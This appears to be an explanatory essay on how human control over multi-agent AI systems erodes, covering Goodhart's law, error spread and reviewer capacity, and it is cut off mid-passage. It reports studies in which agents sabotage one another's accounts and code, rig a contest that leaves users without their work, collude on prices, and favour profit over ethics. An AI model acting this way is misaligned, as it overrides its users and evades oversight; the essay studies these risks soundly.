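# Loss of human control over optimised multi-agent systems as operators change

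## What control over a system of agents is and who can hold it

People lose control over a system of AI agents when those who built or run it can no longer get it to do what they intend, or can no longer change what it does. Two older fields study related problems. Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, has dealt since the 1940s with fast processes and their slower supervisors. Management theory deals with people who act on someone else's behalf and may have other interests. Systems of AI agents raise both problems, because the agents act quickly and the people who run them are often not the people who designed them.

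An agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions. Developers now usually build agents on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another. A swarm is a large multi-agent system whose members divide the work without a fixed human-made hierarchy.

In a hypothetical example, a software firm builds purchasing agents for a group of twelve hospitals. One agent forecasts how many gloves, catheters and infusion bags each ward will use, another negotiates with suppliers, a third places the orders and a fourth monitors the budget. The firm is the designer because it builds the system and sets its first objective and limits. It tunes the agents to lower the average price per item. This tuning is a form of optimisation, which is any process, such as training, search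 or competition, that selects what scores best on some measure. Price per item is a proxy, a measure used in place of a goal that is harder to measure. The hospitals' goal is to have the right supplies on the ward at a price they can afford.

For two years the hospital group's own purchasing department runs the agents. As their operator, it can instruct, change or stop them. Then the group outsources its purchasing, and a contractor takes over the agents with their supplier accounts, access rights and records. In this handover, the contractor becomes the operator, while the group remains the principal, the body the agents act for.

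### Control as setting and achieving goals

Much writing on loss of control never defines control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from that gap and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of such states. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, since it happens whatever anyone does, and nobody can control whether they win an honest lottery.

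The definition separates the entity that sets a goal from the system that entity uses to reach it. An entity may be a person, a company or a loose group such as a research community, and its system may contain other entities. For example, the hospital group sets the goal of keeping its wards well stocked, and its system for doing so includes both the agents and the contractor, which has goals of its own.

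Chin and colleagues define control using a function f(g, s) of a goal g and a system s. Its value is "yes" when g is plausible and s has a high chance of bringing it about. An entity is in control of g if it has some system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. The group may well be in control of the goal "spending stays within budget" but not of the goal "no ward runs out of infusion bags". Whether it is in control of its purchasing therefore depends on which goal is meant.

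### Four requirements, and how each fails

On this account, an entity in control must be able to set and reset its goals, and it must have a working control loop, enough capacity to handle disturbances, and sub-goals that serve its larger goals. The purchasing system can fail to meet any of these conditions.

An operator may be unable to change the agents' goals. When a factory fire makes infusion bags scarce, the hospital group decides that security of supply now matters more than price. The contractor can edit the supplier list and the spending caps, but the agents' preference for low prices comes from training that only the firm can redo, and the firm wants a new contract first. The group therefore has no way to give the agents its new goal. Chin and colleagues also describe a milder form of this problem, in which an organisation keeps an outdated goal because replacing the expensive system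 that pursues it would cost too much. They connect the difficulty with corrigibility. A system is corrigible if it allows its legitimate operator to correct, change or stop it.

A control loop is the repeated cycle of observing a system, deciding what to do, and intervening. Observation can miss problems. The contractor's dashboard shows the month's average price and the share of orders that arrived on time, and both can look excellent while one hospital has forty boxes of catheters in the wrong size. Deciding can fail even when the data are good. Chin and colleagues draw on Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem that a good regulator needs a model of what it regulates. If nobody told the contractor why the agents split large orders among several suppliers, its staff cannot tell whether the splitting is a sensible precaution or a fault. Intervention can come too late, for example when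 the contractor halts the ordering agent after the negotiating agent has accepted binding terms.

The capacity to meet disturbances is called requisite variety, after Ashby's 1956 law that a system must be able to respond to as wide a range of disturbances as its environment produces. A heating system lacks it if it is too weak for a blizzard or reads the temperature only once a year. Suppose the agents place 3,000 orders on a quiet day, and the contractor employs two reviewers who can each check 100. Together they can check one order in fifteen, and a smaller share on busier days.

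Those who have this capacity may not use it. The contractor could suspend all ordering, but it must pay a fine under its contract for every late delivery, so it lets doubtful orders through. Chin and colleagues call what a system can do its intrinsic variety and what it will do its effective variety, and only effective variety counts towards control. They cite the payments company Klarna, which reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna shrank its workforce, later admitted that it had gone too far, and began hiring again.

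The contractor might respond to the shortage of reviewers by giving the agents more latitude. This helps with disturbances, but it also gives the agents more ways to work against the group's purposes. Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned when acting on one furthers the other, and misaligned when acting on one endangers the other. Suppose the hospitals need 40,000 gloves, which cost 8 cents each, or $3,200 in all. The negotiating agent instead buys a lot of 100,000 at 5 cents each, for $5,000. The price per glove is more than a third lower, but if the surplus expires in a warehouse, the group has paid 12.5 cents for every glove it used.

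Agents can also work at cross-purposes even when each serves a reasonable goal. Chin and colleagues describe two Amazon booksellers whose repricing programs reacted to each other's prices until one book was priced at more than $23 million. Goals that agree at the start may also diverge later. In goal drift, an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned goal over time.

### Degrees of control, and whose it is

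Any of these failures can be partial. Goals form a hierarchy, from routine operational goals up to strategic ones and ideals, and an entity can lose a low-level goal while keeping the higher goal above it. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments but sank because five ruptured. A hospital that receives the wrong gloves borrows some from its neighbour, but if the same error affects the anaesthetics of all twelve hospitals, surgeons cancel operations. The yes-or-no function is compatible with degrees of control, because how much control an entity has depends on how many goals get a "yes", how high they are in the hierarchy, and how strict a standard of reliability one applies.

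The answer also depends on whose goals one has in mind. Suppose the hospital group pays the contractor a bonus for every cent it takes off the average price. With the glove purchase, the contractor used the agents to reach its own goal, but the hospital group lost control of its spending on gloves. It would be true that humans are still in control, but that would not help the group.

One party can lose control without anyone else, including an AI, gaining anything. When the book reached $23 million, neither seller could sell it, Amazon earned nothing from it, and the repricing programs had not acquired power over anyone. If the suppliers also adopt agents, and these send the hospitals ten thousand revised quotes a day, the disruption alone may make the hospital group lose control of purchasing, even though every program is doing exactly what its owner asked. Several parties can also lose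 control together. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces in 2025. A fault at one of them could disable the agents of the hospital group and its suppliers at the same time.

Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss at length, would reject the term "control" because they hold that outsiders can only perturb a social system, not command it. One reply is that perturbing a system skilfully, by watching how it works and shaping its conditions, is already control in the sense of reaching goals reliably. That reply seems right, if incomplete, and it suits agents, which people mostly steer by setting objectives and limits and seldom by directing each action.

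### Narrower definitions

Most official definitions reserve the term "loss of control" for more severe cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. The report, published in February 2026, found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise includes only cases with no clear path to regaining control, whether people passively cede it or AI systems actively undermine it.

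Other definitions focus on oversight. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists several, including one from the research organisation RAND, which defines loss of control as the failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

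The shortage of infusion bags meets neither definition. It falls far short of the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because the contractor can switch the agents off and order by telephone, at some expense. The European wording does not cover it either, because "humans" can still modify the model. The firm's engineers can do so, but they do not work for the party that needs the change. Definitions framed in terms of "anyone" or "humans" therefore exclude a kind of loss that handovers produce, in which one organisation loses control because another holds the means of correction.

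A definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, comes closer. As quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from open sources, it says that loss of control occurs when an AI system departs so far from its authorised constraints that "the human operator" can no longer prevent or constrain unintended outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state. A contractor that takes over the agents without receiving their earlier version lacks that last option from the day of the handover.

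The narrow reading is still reasonable. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it because catastrophic cases need different and more urgent treatment than other cases. Chin and colleagues count a missed train as a loss of control, but emergency planners can't use a term that broad without also knowing how high the lost goal ranked and whether it can be recovered. The evidence for the narrow kind remains thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, found only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios and treated this as a reason to continue monitoring.

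The two readings may describe different stages of the same process. *Signals in the Noise* contrasts the older view, that control is lost when a capable system crosses a threshold, with accounts in which control erodes through drift and dependency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades losses by level, with ineffective corrective measures and large-scale harm at Level 5, and predicts that the loss will emerge gradually in most cases. The broad definition is more useful for a system that changes hands because it includes early losses that somebody can still repair.

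### Wiener's machine that nobody can interrupt in time

The worry is much older than language models. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and so always stays open to human interference. One of his counterexamples was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer.

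Wiener's main argument was that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but too late for their criticism to matter, because the machine may already have finished its task. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have shut the factory down on any day, but he lacked the information that would have made him do it. Wiener compared this lack of information to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he can no longer sense the position of his body.

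The factory fails two of Chin and colleagues' requirements because its owner senses too little and its output target no longer matches his interest in profit. Wiener linked the two requirements, writing that people who start a machine with whose operation they "cannot efficiently interfere" had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. The first objective matters more when there is less chance to correct the machine later.

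He also noted that automated programming deprives "the designer and operator" of an effective understanding of the machine's steps. His examples involve one owner and one machine, so he did not need to separate the two roles. The recent frameworks do not go much beyond this case. Chin and colleagues leave the dynamics of several interacting agents to later work, and Barrett and colleagues limit their analysis to a simple control system in its operating phase, without multiple AI agents.

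### Three places from which a system can be steered

Designers direct the purchasing system through its objective, its training and the limits they built in. These choices still affect the system after the firm's engineers have moved to other projects. Later operators direct it by instructing the agents, changing their settings and access, and stopping them.

The agents' own behaviour is the third. Chin and colleagues are willing to treat an AI as an entity that sets goals once its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, without making any claim about consciousness. If a negotiating agent starts holding back orders until the end of the quarter because suppliers discount more then, it gives the whole system a purchasing policy that nobody at the firm or the contractor chose. Wiener expected a conflict between wanting a machine intelligent enough to help and wanting it subservient enough to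 obey, because he thought complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible.

These three sources of control can conflict over a single order. The firm trained the agents to favour the cheapest infusion bags, the contractor has told them to use two approved suppliers, and the negotiating agent is waiting for the quarter to end. The hospital group, which needs the bags and pays for them, has none of the three kinds of control. Its wishes reach the agents only if the firm built them in or the contractor passes them on.

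## How optimisation by many agents departs from its designers' purpose

Tuning the purchasing agents on price per item helps the hospitals at first, because they pay less for the supplies they need. But an agent that keeps looking for lower prices also finds more offers that are cheap for a bad reason, such as the glove lot that expired in a warehouse. This pattern is called Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The name comes from a remark that the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975.

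### What selection does to a flawed measure

Suppose the negotiating agent gives each offer a score M = G + E, where G is the offer's true value to the hospitals and E is an error. Let G and E be independent and each follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent collects n offers and accepts the one with the highest score.

The variances of independent quantities add, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.24. Multiplying by √2 gives the average score of the accepted offer, which is 2.18 with 10 offers and 4.58 with 1,000. Because G and E have the same distribution and contribute equally to the sum, each accounts on average for half of any given score. The accepted offer is therefore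 worth 1.09 on average with 10 offers and 2.29 with 1,000, and its score exceeds its value by the same amounts.

The hundredfold larger search was worth doing because it added 1.20 in true value. It also added 1.20 to the overstatement, so a contractor that budgets on the scores is now wrong by more than twice as much. In general, true value makes up Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)) of the score, so its share is smaller when the proxy is noisier. If the error's standard deviation doubles, that share drops from a half to a fifth, and the best of 1,000 offers has a true value of only 1.45.

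Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this kind of case benign. They proved that when the goal and the error are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, true value rises without limit as selection becomes stricter, but the correlation between score and value among the selected candidates falls towards zero. The scores would be nearly useless to a buyer for ranking the top few offers, but those offers would probably all be good.

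### When the error has a heavy tail

The benign result depends on large errors being extremely rare. A standard normal variable exceeds 5 only about once in 3.5 million draws. For a heavy-tailed variable, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so enormous values occur more often.

Misread units are a rough model of such a tail. For example, the agent might take a price per glove for a price per box. If this happens to one offer in 1,000 and adds between 10 and 1,000 to its score, any misread offer beats every correctly read one. The misread offer's true value is 0 on average, because the misreading is unrelated to quality.

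| Offers collected | True value of the accepted offer, normal error only | Chance of at least one misread offer | True value with misread offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | nearly 100% | about 0 |

With misread offers in the pool, the gain peaks somewhere above 100 offers and then vanishes, although the winning score keeps rising.

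Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose candidates are selected when their score, the sum of true value and error, exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected candidates returns to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises, so the benefit of selection disappears. This happens because a very high score most likely combines one extreme error with an ordinary true value. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the average true value instead grows without limit.

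El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Harm can arise when error and value are linked. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values, much as a supplier with poor products might spend the most to make its offers look good. For one setting of the error's tail, doubling the threshold cuts the expected true value to a quarter. In this example, a lighter tail makes the decline faster, so a light tail does not guarantee safety.

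Kwa and colleagues also warn about dependence between error and true value. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre candidates have any error. Strict selection then fills the shortlist with mediocre candidates, because lucky errors raise some of their scores above those of excellent candidates.

### Failures that need several optimisers

In these calculations, a single agent chooses among offers that nobody has arranged to mislead it. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes five failures that can occur when other agents are optimising too. All arise because each agent works from a simplified model of its surroundings that omits or misjudges what the other agents will do.

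In accidental steering, several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. Manheim's example is overfishing, where each fleet sees only its own waters while the total catch destroys the stock. Suppose each of the twelve hospitals has its own ordering agent, and each agent takes 80 boxes of infusion bags from a regional reserve that can spare 900. No single order looks excessive, but they total 960. The repricing programs that drove a book's price past $23 million are another example.

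Coordination failure occurs when agents clash even though their goals are compatible. Scientists who compete for a fixed pool of grants can put so much effort into applications that their research suffers. Two purchasing agents that serve the same hospital group can bid up the price of a batch of supplies that either could have bought for both.

Adversarial misalignment requires an opponent that understands the agent's model better than the agent understands the opponent. Financial traders can make genuine trades to start a price movement, wait for other programs to follow it, and profit from the change. Similarly, a supplier that has worked out the negotiating agent's scoring rule can submit the offers that the rule overrates, so the error E would no longer be due to chance.

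An opponent can also interfere with the evidence an agent relies on. Input spoofing means feeding the agent false information, such as fake product reviews or stock-market orders that a trader intends to cancel. Filtering means hiding true information from it, for example by discouraging dissatisfied customers from leaving reviews.

Goal co-option goes further: the opponent controls something the agent runs on or relies on. The opponent may change the reward, intercept the output or alter stored data. Manheim cites an attack in which changing a limited number of training labels severely damaged a classifier's performance. In the purchasing system, somebody with access to the supplier database could mark a banned supplier as approved, and the agents would order from it while following their instructions.

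Manheim illustrated these failures with toy models, which show that the failures can happen but not how often. He judged the failures seen by then to be minimally disruptive and expected worse from more sophisticated agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) found his focus on over-optimisation helpful but too narrow for some risks. They instead sort failures by the agents' incentives into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although people want them to compete. The report lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, lack of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and weak multi-agent security.

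Manheim's five categories don't list collusion separately, but it is easy to produce. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs each tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed all direct communication, the agents used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

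### Why good agents do not add up to a good group

Each seller in that game pursued profit as instructed, at the customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues point out more generally that aligning every agent with the party it serves cannot prevent conflict if the parties' interests diverge. A group can also fail when everyone involved wants the same thing.

One reason is that small faults compound. If six agents handle a task in turn and each independently preserves a safety requirement 95% of the time, all six preserve it only 74% of the time. But agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice at the same time, so they are not independent. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their shared code the same name. In another, agents that had no other way to coordinate flooded a job queue with 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

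Groups of agents can also fail to use information their members have. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four agents shared favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that favoured the better one. Groups running on the company's Mythos 5 model voted for the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

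In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that behave ethically alone also do so in a team. The lead researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal. Each scenario was based on conduct that had led a US federal agency to take action against a company or individual. In the teams, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one acting as communications director wrote the proposal. The single agent received the same list of roles and had to simulate their discussion.

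Seven language models graded the proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for compliance with Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The other two tasks involved writing software. One called for a news recommender that could gain more views by spreading misinformation, and the other for a policy for treating possible sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

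With Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored an average of 2.92 points higher on ethics. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. People also rated 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents 0.72 and the teams 0.38. Only one layperson rated each proposal, so these ratings are better evidence of the gap's direction than of its size.

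One task concerned a bank whose most profitable borrowers were often poorer households and members of minorities who kept extending their loans. In the example Shen and colleagues print, the single agent refused to target these borrowers and proposed fairer products, scoring 7 for ethics and 2 for business. The team of agents recommended concentrating on districts with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents for "regulatory defense", scoring 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

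The transcripts suggest how this happens. A manager divides the work, and an agent that only has to calculate revenue never considers who pays it. When agents objected, their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one news run, an agent documented the aim of minimising misinformation while another wrote ranking code that rewarded misinformation. Of the team's 50 recommended articles, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for the single agent, and the team's articles drew 4.1 million views, compared with the single agent's 2.7 million. Teams also tried a wider variety of approaches, and a wider search finds more solutions that score well by neglecting whatever the score leaves out.

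However, the ethics gap varies by model and task. Moving to the newer Opus 4.5 reduced the gap, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.142 in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, partly because GPT-4.1 already scored low when it worked alone. Better training of individual agents can therefore improve the group's behaviour, but confirming the improvement requires testing the group.

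### Three agents and one codebase

The teams in that study shared a task, but Anthropic also examined what happens when agents receive incompatible tasks, in an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model each had to translate the same Python program, which ran on a shared machine, into a different programming language. The copies did not know at first that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and there were 120 episodes per model.

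All the models quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code that they disguised as another agent's work. None of their instructions called for sabotage, and each assignment was harmless in itself.

With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes of the conflict either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had won by force and then restored the others' access. Capability alone does not explain the better endings, because more capable models could also act forcefully sooner.

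In many of the peaceful episodes, the agents cleaned up their code and asked for a human to intervene. In several episodes with Mythos 5, they settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which version of the program ran best. The agent programming in Rust looked for a criterion that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' assignments. An agreement among agents can therefore leave two of three users without what they asked for and without a say in the decision.

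Anthropic ran these tests on its own models in a situation built to produce conflict, so they do not measure how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use. However, they show that a group of agents can cause harm even when each agent's instruction is harmless.

### Does strong optimisation end in loss of control?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for the much more general conclusion that, without a principled limit, continued optimisation of general-purpose AI is liable to end in irreversible loss of control. Their argument has four steps, with different support for each.

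The paper begins by claiming that training almost never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective. The model may be unable to represent the ideal solution, the training data are finite, and training stops short of the best fit. This is standard statistical theory and hard to dispute. The paper also assumes that none of these three errors can be negative, but the third can be, because a model that stops short of the best fit to its training data can do better on new cases. The overall shortfall remains, but less optimisation can sometimes reduce it, which matters when choosing a remedy.

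Maier and colleagues next argue, but do not prove, that the objective itself misses part of what its designers want. The purchasing system makes this easy to accept, because nobody can write down everything the hospitals need as a formula. However, knowing that a gap exists does not tell us how large it is or how it changes under optimisation pressure.

The argument then depends on whether the gap leads to harm. The theorems cover only certain distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge, and they describe what happens as selection becomes ever stricter, whereas real training is finite. Maier and colleagues nevertheless call the harmful regime a "plausible default", because a system can go wrong along the many dimensions that its objective leaves open. This is the weakest step in the argument, because not knowing the tail of the error is a reason for caution but not evidence that the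 tail is heavy.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, programs trained to predict how people would rate a text, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. But they also cite earlier experiments in which optimising such scores too much reduced true quality, and they suspect that error and value were not independent. Strong optimisation could therefore cause harm, but no theorem shows that it normally does.

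A harmful result is not necessarily a loss of control. If the best-scoring offer turns out to be worthless, the hospital group can return the goods and change the scoring rule. Maier and colleagues connect harmful results to loss of control through instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to find it useful to stay in operation, gain resources and resist changes to their goals. They support this idea with earlier theoretical work and laboratory experiments, and cite critics who dispute that it is inevitable. It does not follow from any result about Goodhart's law. The codebase experiment lends it some support, since agents with an ordinary programming task fought off interference. That support is limited because the interference came from other agents, and many of the agents fighting it called for a human.

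Maier and colleagues propose stopping optimisation early or restricting the model's capacity. In the table of misread offers, stopping at 100 offers is far better than going on to 10,000, but only a buyer who knew the rate of misreadings could choose that number in advance. A buyer who did not know the rate could still find a good stopping point by inspecting the goods after searches of different sizes, because gloves can go back to the supplier. Where the first serious mistake is irreversible, the buyer cannot experiment in this way, so the case for setting a limit beforehand is much stronger.

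A limit also has to restrict the right thing. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, but Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when measured rewards have a heavy tail. For example, an output that scores 1,000 raises the average by about 1 even if the model produces it only once in 1,000 attempts, and such a rare change incurs almost no penalty.

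A quantiliser avoids some of this by choosing at random among the highest-scoring options instead of taking the highest. If the buyer picks at random from the top 1% of a large pool of offers, about one pick in ten is misread, and the average true value is about 1.7 however large the pool becomes. Manheim notes that such methods can prevent accidental over-optimisation but do not protect against opponents or failures that arise from interaction.

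Better measures also help, and Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies. Averaging four scores whose normal errors are independent raises the true value of the top-scoring of 1,000 offers from 2.29 to 2.90 and reduces the overstatement to 0.72. If all four scores rely on the same faulty database, averaging does not remove the error they share. Capping the scores removes freak values, but a capped reward can also make an agent ignore real extremes. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent would no longer have a reason to avoid a huge loss.

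Making these improvements to each hospital's agent separately would not save the regional reserve of infusion bags. Each agent could measure its own ward's needs perfectly, search no further than necessary and still order 80 boxes. A limit of 75 boxes per hospital would keep the total at 900, but whoever sets it needs to know about all twelve orders.

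## Why human correction arrives too late

Whoever sets a joint limit on the twelve hospitals' orders also has to learn in time when the agents are about to break it. Each stage of the control loop (noticing a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting) takes time, and the agents keep working in the meantime.

### One fault on its way through the loop

Suppose the contractor has grown and now runs 400 ordering agents for its clients. At 4 p.m. on a Monday, one of them starts repeating orders. A supplier has become slow to confirm orders, and the agent has written in its working notes that it should resend any order not confirmed within a minute. It places six duplicate orders an hour, worth $400 each.

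Nobody notices until seven the next morning, when a storekeeper finds two identical deliveries. The contractor's staff need an hour and a half to trace them to the slow confirmations, because each order looks correct by itself. Their manager takes an hour to decide whether to suspend the agent, because that will delay other deliveries and lead to fines. A technician then spends half an hour finding the right account and suspends the agent at ten.

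If a fault does harm at a steady rate, the harm before correction is that rate multiplied by the total delay. Here the harm was $2,400 an hour for 18 hours, or $43,200. Noticing the fault took 15 of those hours. An alarm that alerted staff to duplicates within an hour would cut the delay to four hours and the harm to $9,600, whereas an instant decision by the manager would cut the harm only to $40,800.

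Operators can't rely on testing the agents before use to catch problems earlier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents to handle new situations without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions beforehand. Thorough tests of long sequences also cost more than most operators can afford, and reviewers who see only finished outputs miss many errors. The paper concludes that people must judge the agents' actions during operation, which makes the speed of that judgement critical.

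### Faults that spread

The calculation changes if the ordering agents read one another's notes, because others may copy the habit of resending orders. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models such errors much like infections. While few agents are affected, the model reduces to

s(t + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t).

Here s(t) lists each agent's probability of having the error at step t. δ is the chance that an affected agent drops the error in one step, and β is the chance of picking it up from an affected source. A is the matrix showing which agents read from which, and I is the identity matrix. If every agent reads from k others, the expected number of affected agents changes by a factor of 1 − δ + βk at each step.

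Suppose each step is one hour, δ is 20% and β is 5%. The number of affected agents then grows by 25% an hour if each agent has nine sources, and shrinks by 10% an hour if each has two. The table compares the cost of the duplicates in both cases with the cost when one agent keeps the habit and no other agent copies it.

| Delay before correction | One agent, no spread | Nine sources per agent | Two sources per agent |
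|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $9,600 | $13,800 | $8,300 |
| 15 hours | $36,000 | $263,000 | $19,100 |
| 18 hours | $43,200 | $523,000 | $20,400 |

The last three hours of delay cost $7,200 if the habit doesn't spread and about $260,000 if each agent reads notes from nine sources. With two sources per agent, the habit dies out, and the total cost would stay below $24,000 even if nobody ever intervened. Limiting whose notes each agent reads may therefore reduce losses more than having staff respond faster, although it also slows the spread of useful discoveries.

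In the experiments in *From Spark to Fire*, errors quickly saturated highly connected groups and groups organised around a hub, and accumulated more slowly where communication was decentralised. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how individual agents respond to errors and combines the results to predict how strongly errors will propagate through the whole system. Its tests support predictions of relative strength, which an operator could use to choose between two designs, but not to estimate how many minutes remain once a fault has started.

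### Five reviewers for 400 agents

Suppose each of the 400 agents takes one action a minute that needs checking, such as placing an order or changing a delivery date. The contractor employs five reviewers, who need two minutes per check. They can check 2.5 actions a minute, or 0.6% of the total, which falls far short of requisite variety. Checking every action would take 800 reviewers.

If the reviewers queue the remaining actions for later, the backlog after one eight-hour shift would take them another 159 shifts to clear. If the agents wait for approval instead, each can act only once every 2 hours and 40 minutes. Every action would then be reviewed, but the contractor would lose most of its reason for using agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise notes that effective oversight can undermine the value of letting agents operate autonomously.

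If the reviewers spent only ten seconds on each check, they would cover 7.5% of the actions but have little time to do anything except approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation. Reviewers come to trust automated outputs too much, repeated requests wear down their attention, and over time they may lose the skills to judge the work. All this can happen unnoticed long before anything fails.

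According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval becomes largely a formality unless reviewers can see the relevant evidence, have time to weigh it, and are allowed and able to change the outcome. A reviewer meets none of these conditions if they are shown a duplicate order without the original, have ten seconds to look at it, and are not allowed to suspend the agent.

### Is a random sample enough?

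Checking a random sample of actions, as factories do with their products, is enough to catch common faults. If a share p of all actions is faulty, the chance of finding at least one in n random checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The five reviewers can make twenty checks in eight minutes, which gives them about a 95% chance of finding a fault present in 14% of actions. If they recognise only half the faulty actions they check, the chance is still 77%.

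Twenty checks have only a 0.2% chance of finding a fault present in one action in 10,000. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 checks, or 200 hours of continuous work by all five reviewers. In that time the agents would take 4.8 million actions, about 480 of them faulty. The hospitals can tolerate 480 duplicate boxes of gloves, but not 480 deliveries of an anaesthetic in the wrong concentration.

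A spreading fault is rare at first and becomes easier to find as it does more damage. The duplicates start as one action in 4,000. If the number of agents with the habit grows by 25% an hour, reviewers who sample around the clock have an even chance of seeing a duplicate within about eight hours and a 95% chance within about fourteen, when more than 20 agents have the habit. That is barely sooner than the storekeeper notices, and it assumes that the reviewers can recognise a duplicate without seeing the original.

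Reviewers do better if they choose where to look. If software sends them the most expensive 0.5% of orders, they receive two a minute and can check them all, so they see every faulty order in that group, however rare the fault. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends this kind of arrangement, in which agents need additional authorisation for certain actions and people concentrate on the decisions with the greatest potential impact. But somebody must know in advance where serious faults will appear. A cheap order for the wrong catheter, for example, would never reach a reviewer.

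### One hundred agents and 71 conjectures

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published by Google DeepMind in September 2026, describes an experiment on how agents collaborate in which a fault developed faster than supervisors could respond. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, the researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, ranging from simple problems through classical theorems to open questions. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and an automatic grader accepted or rejected them.

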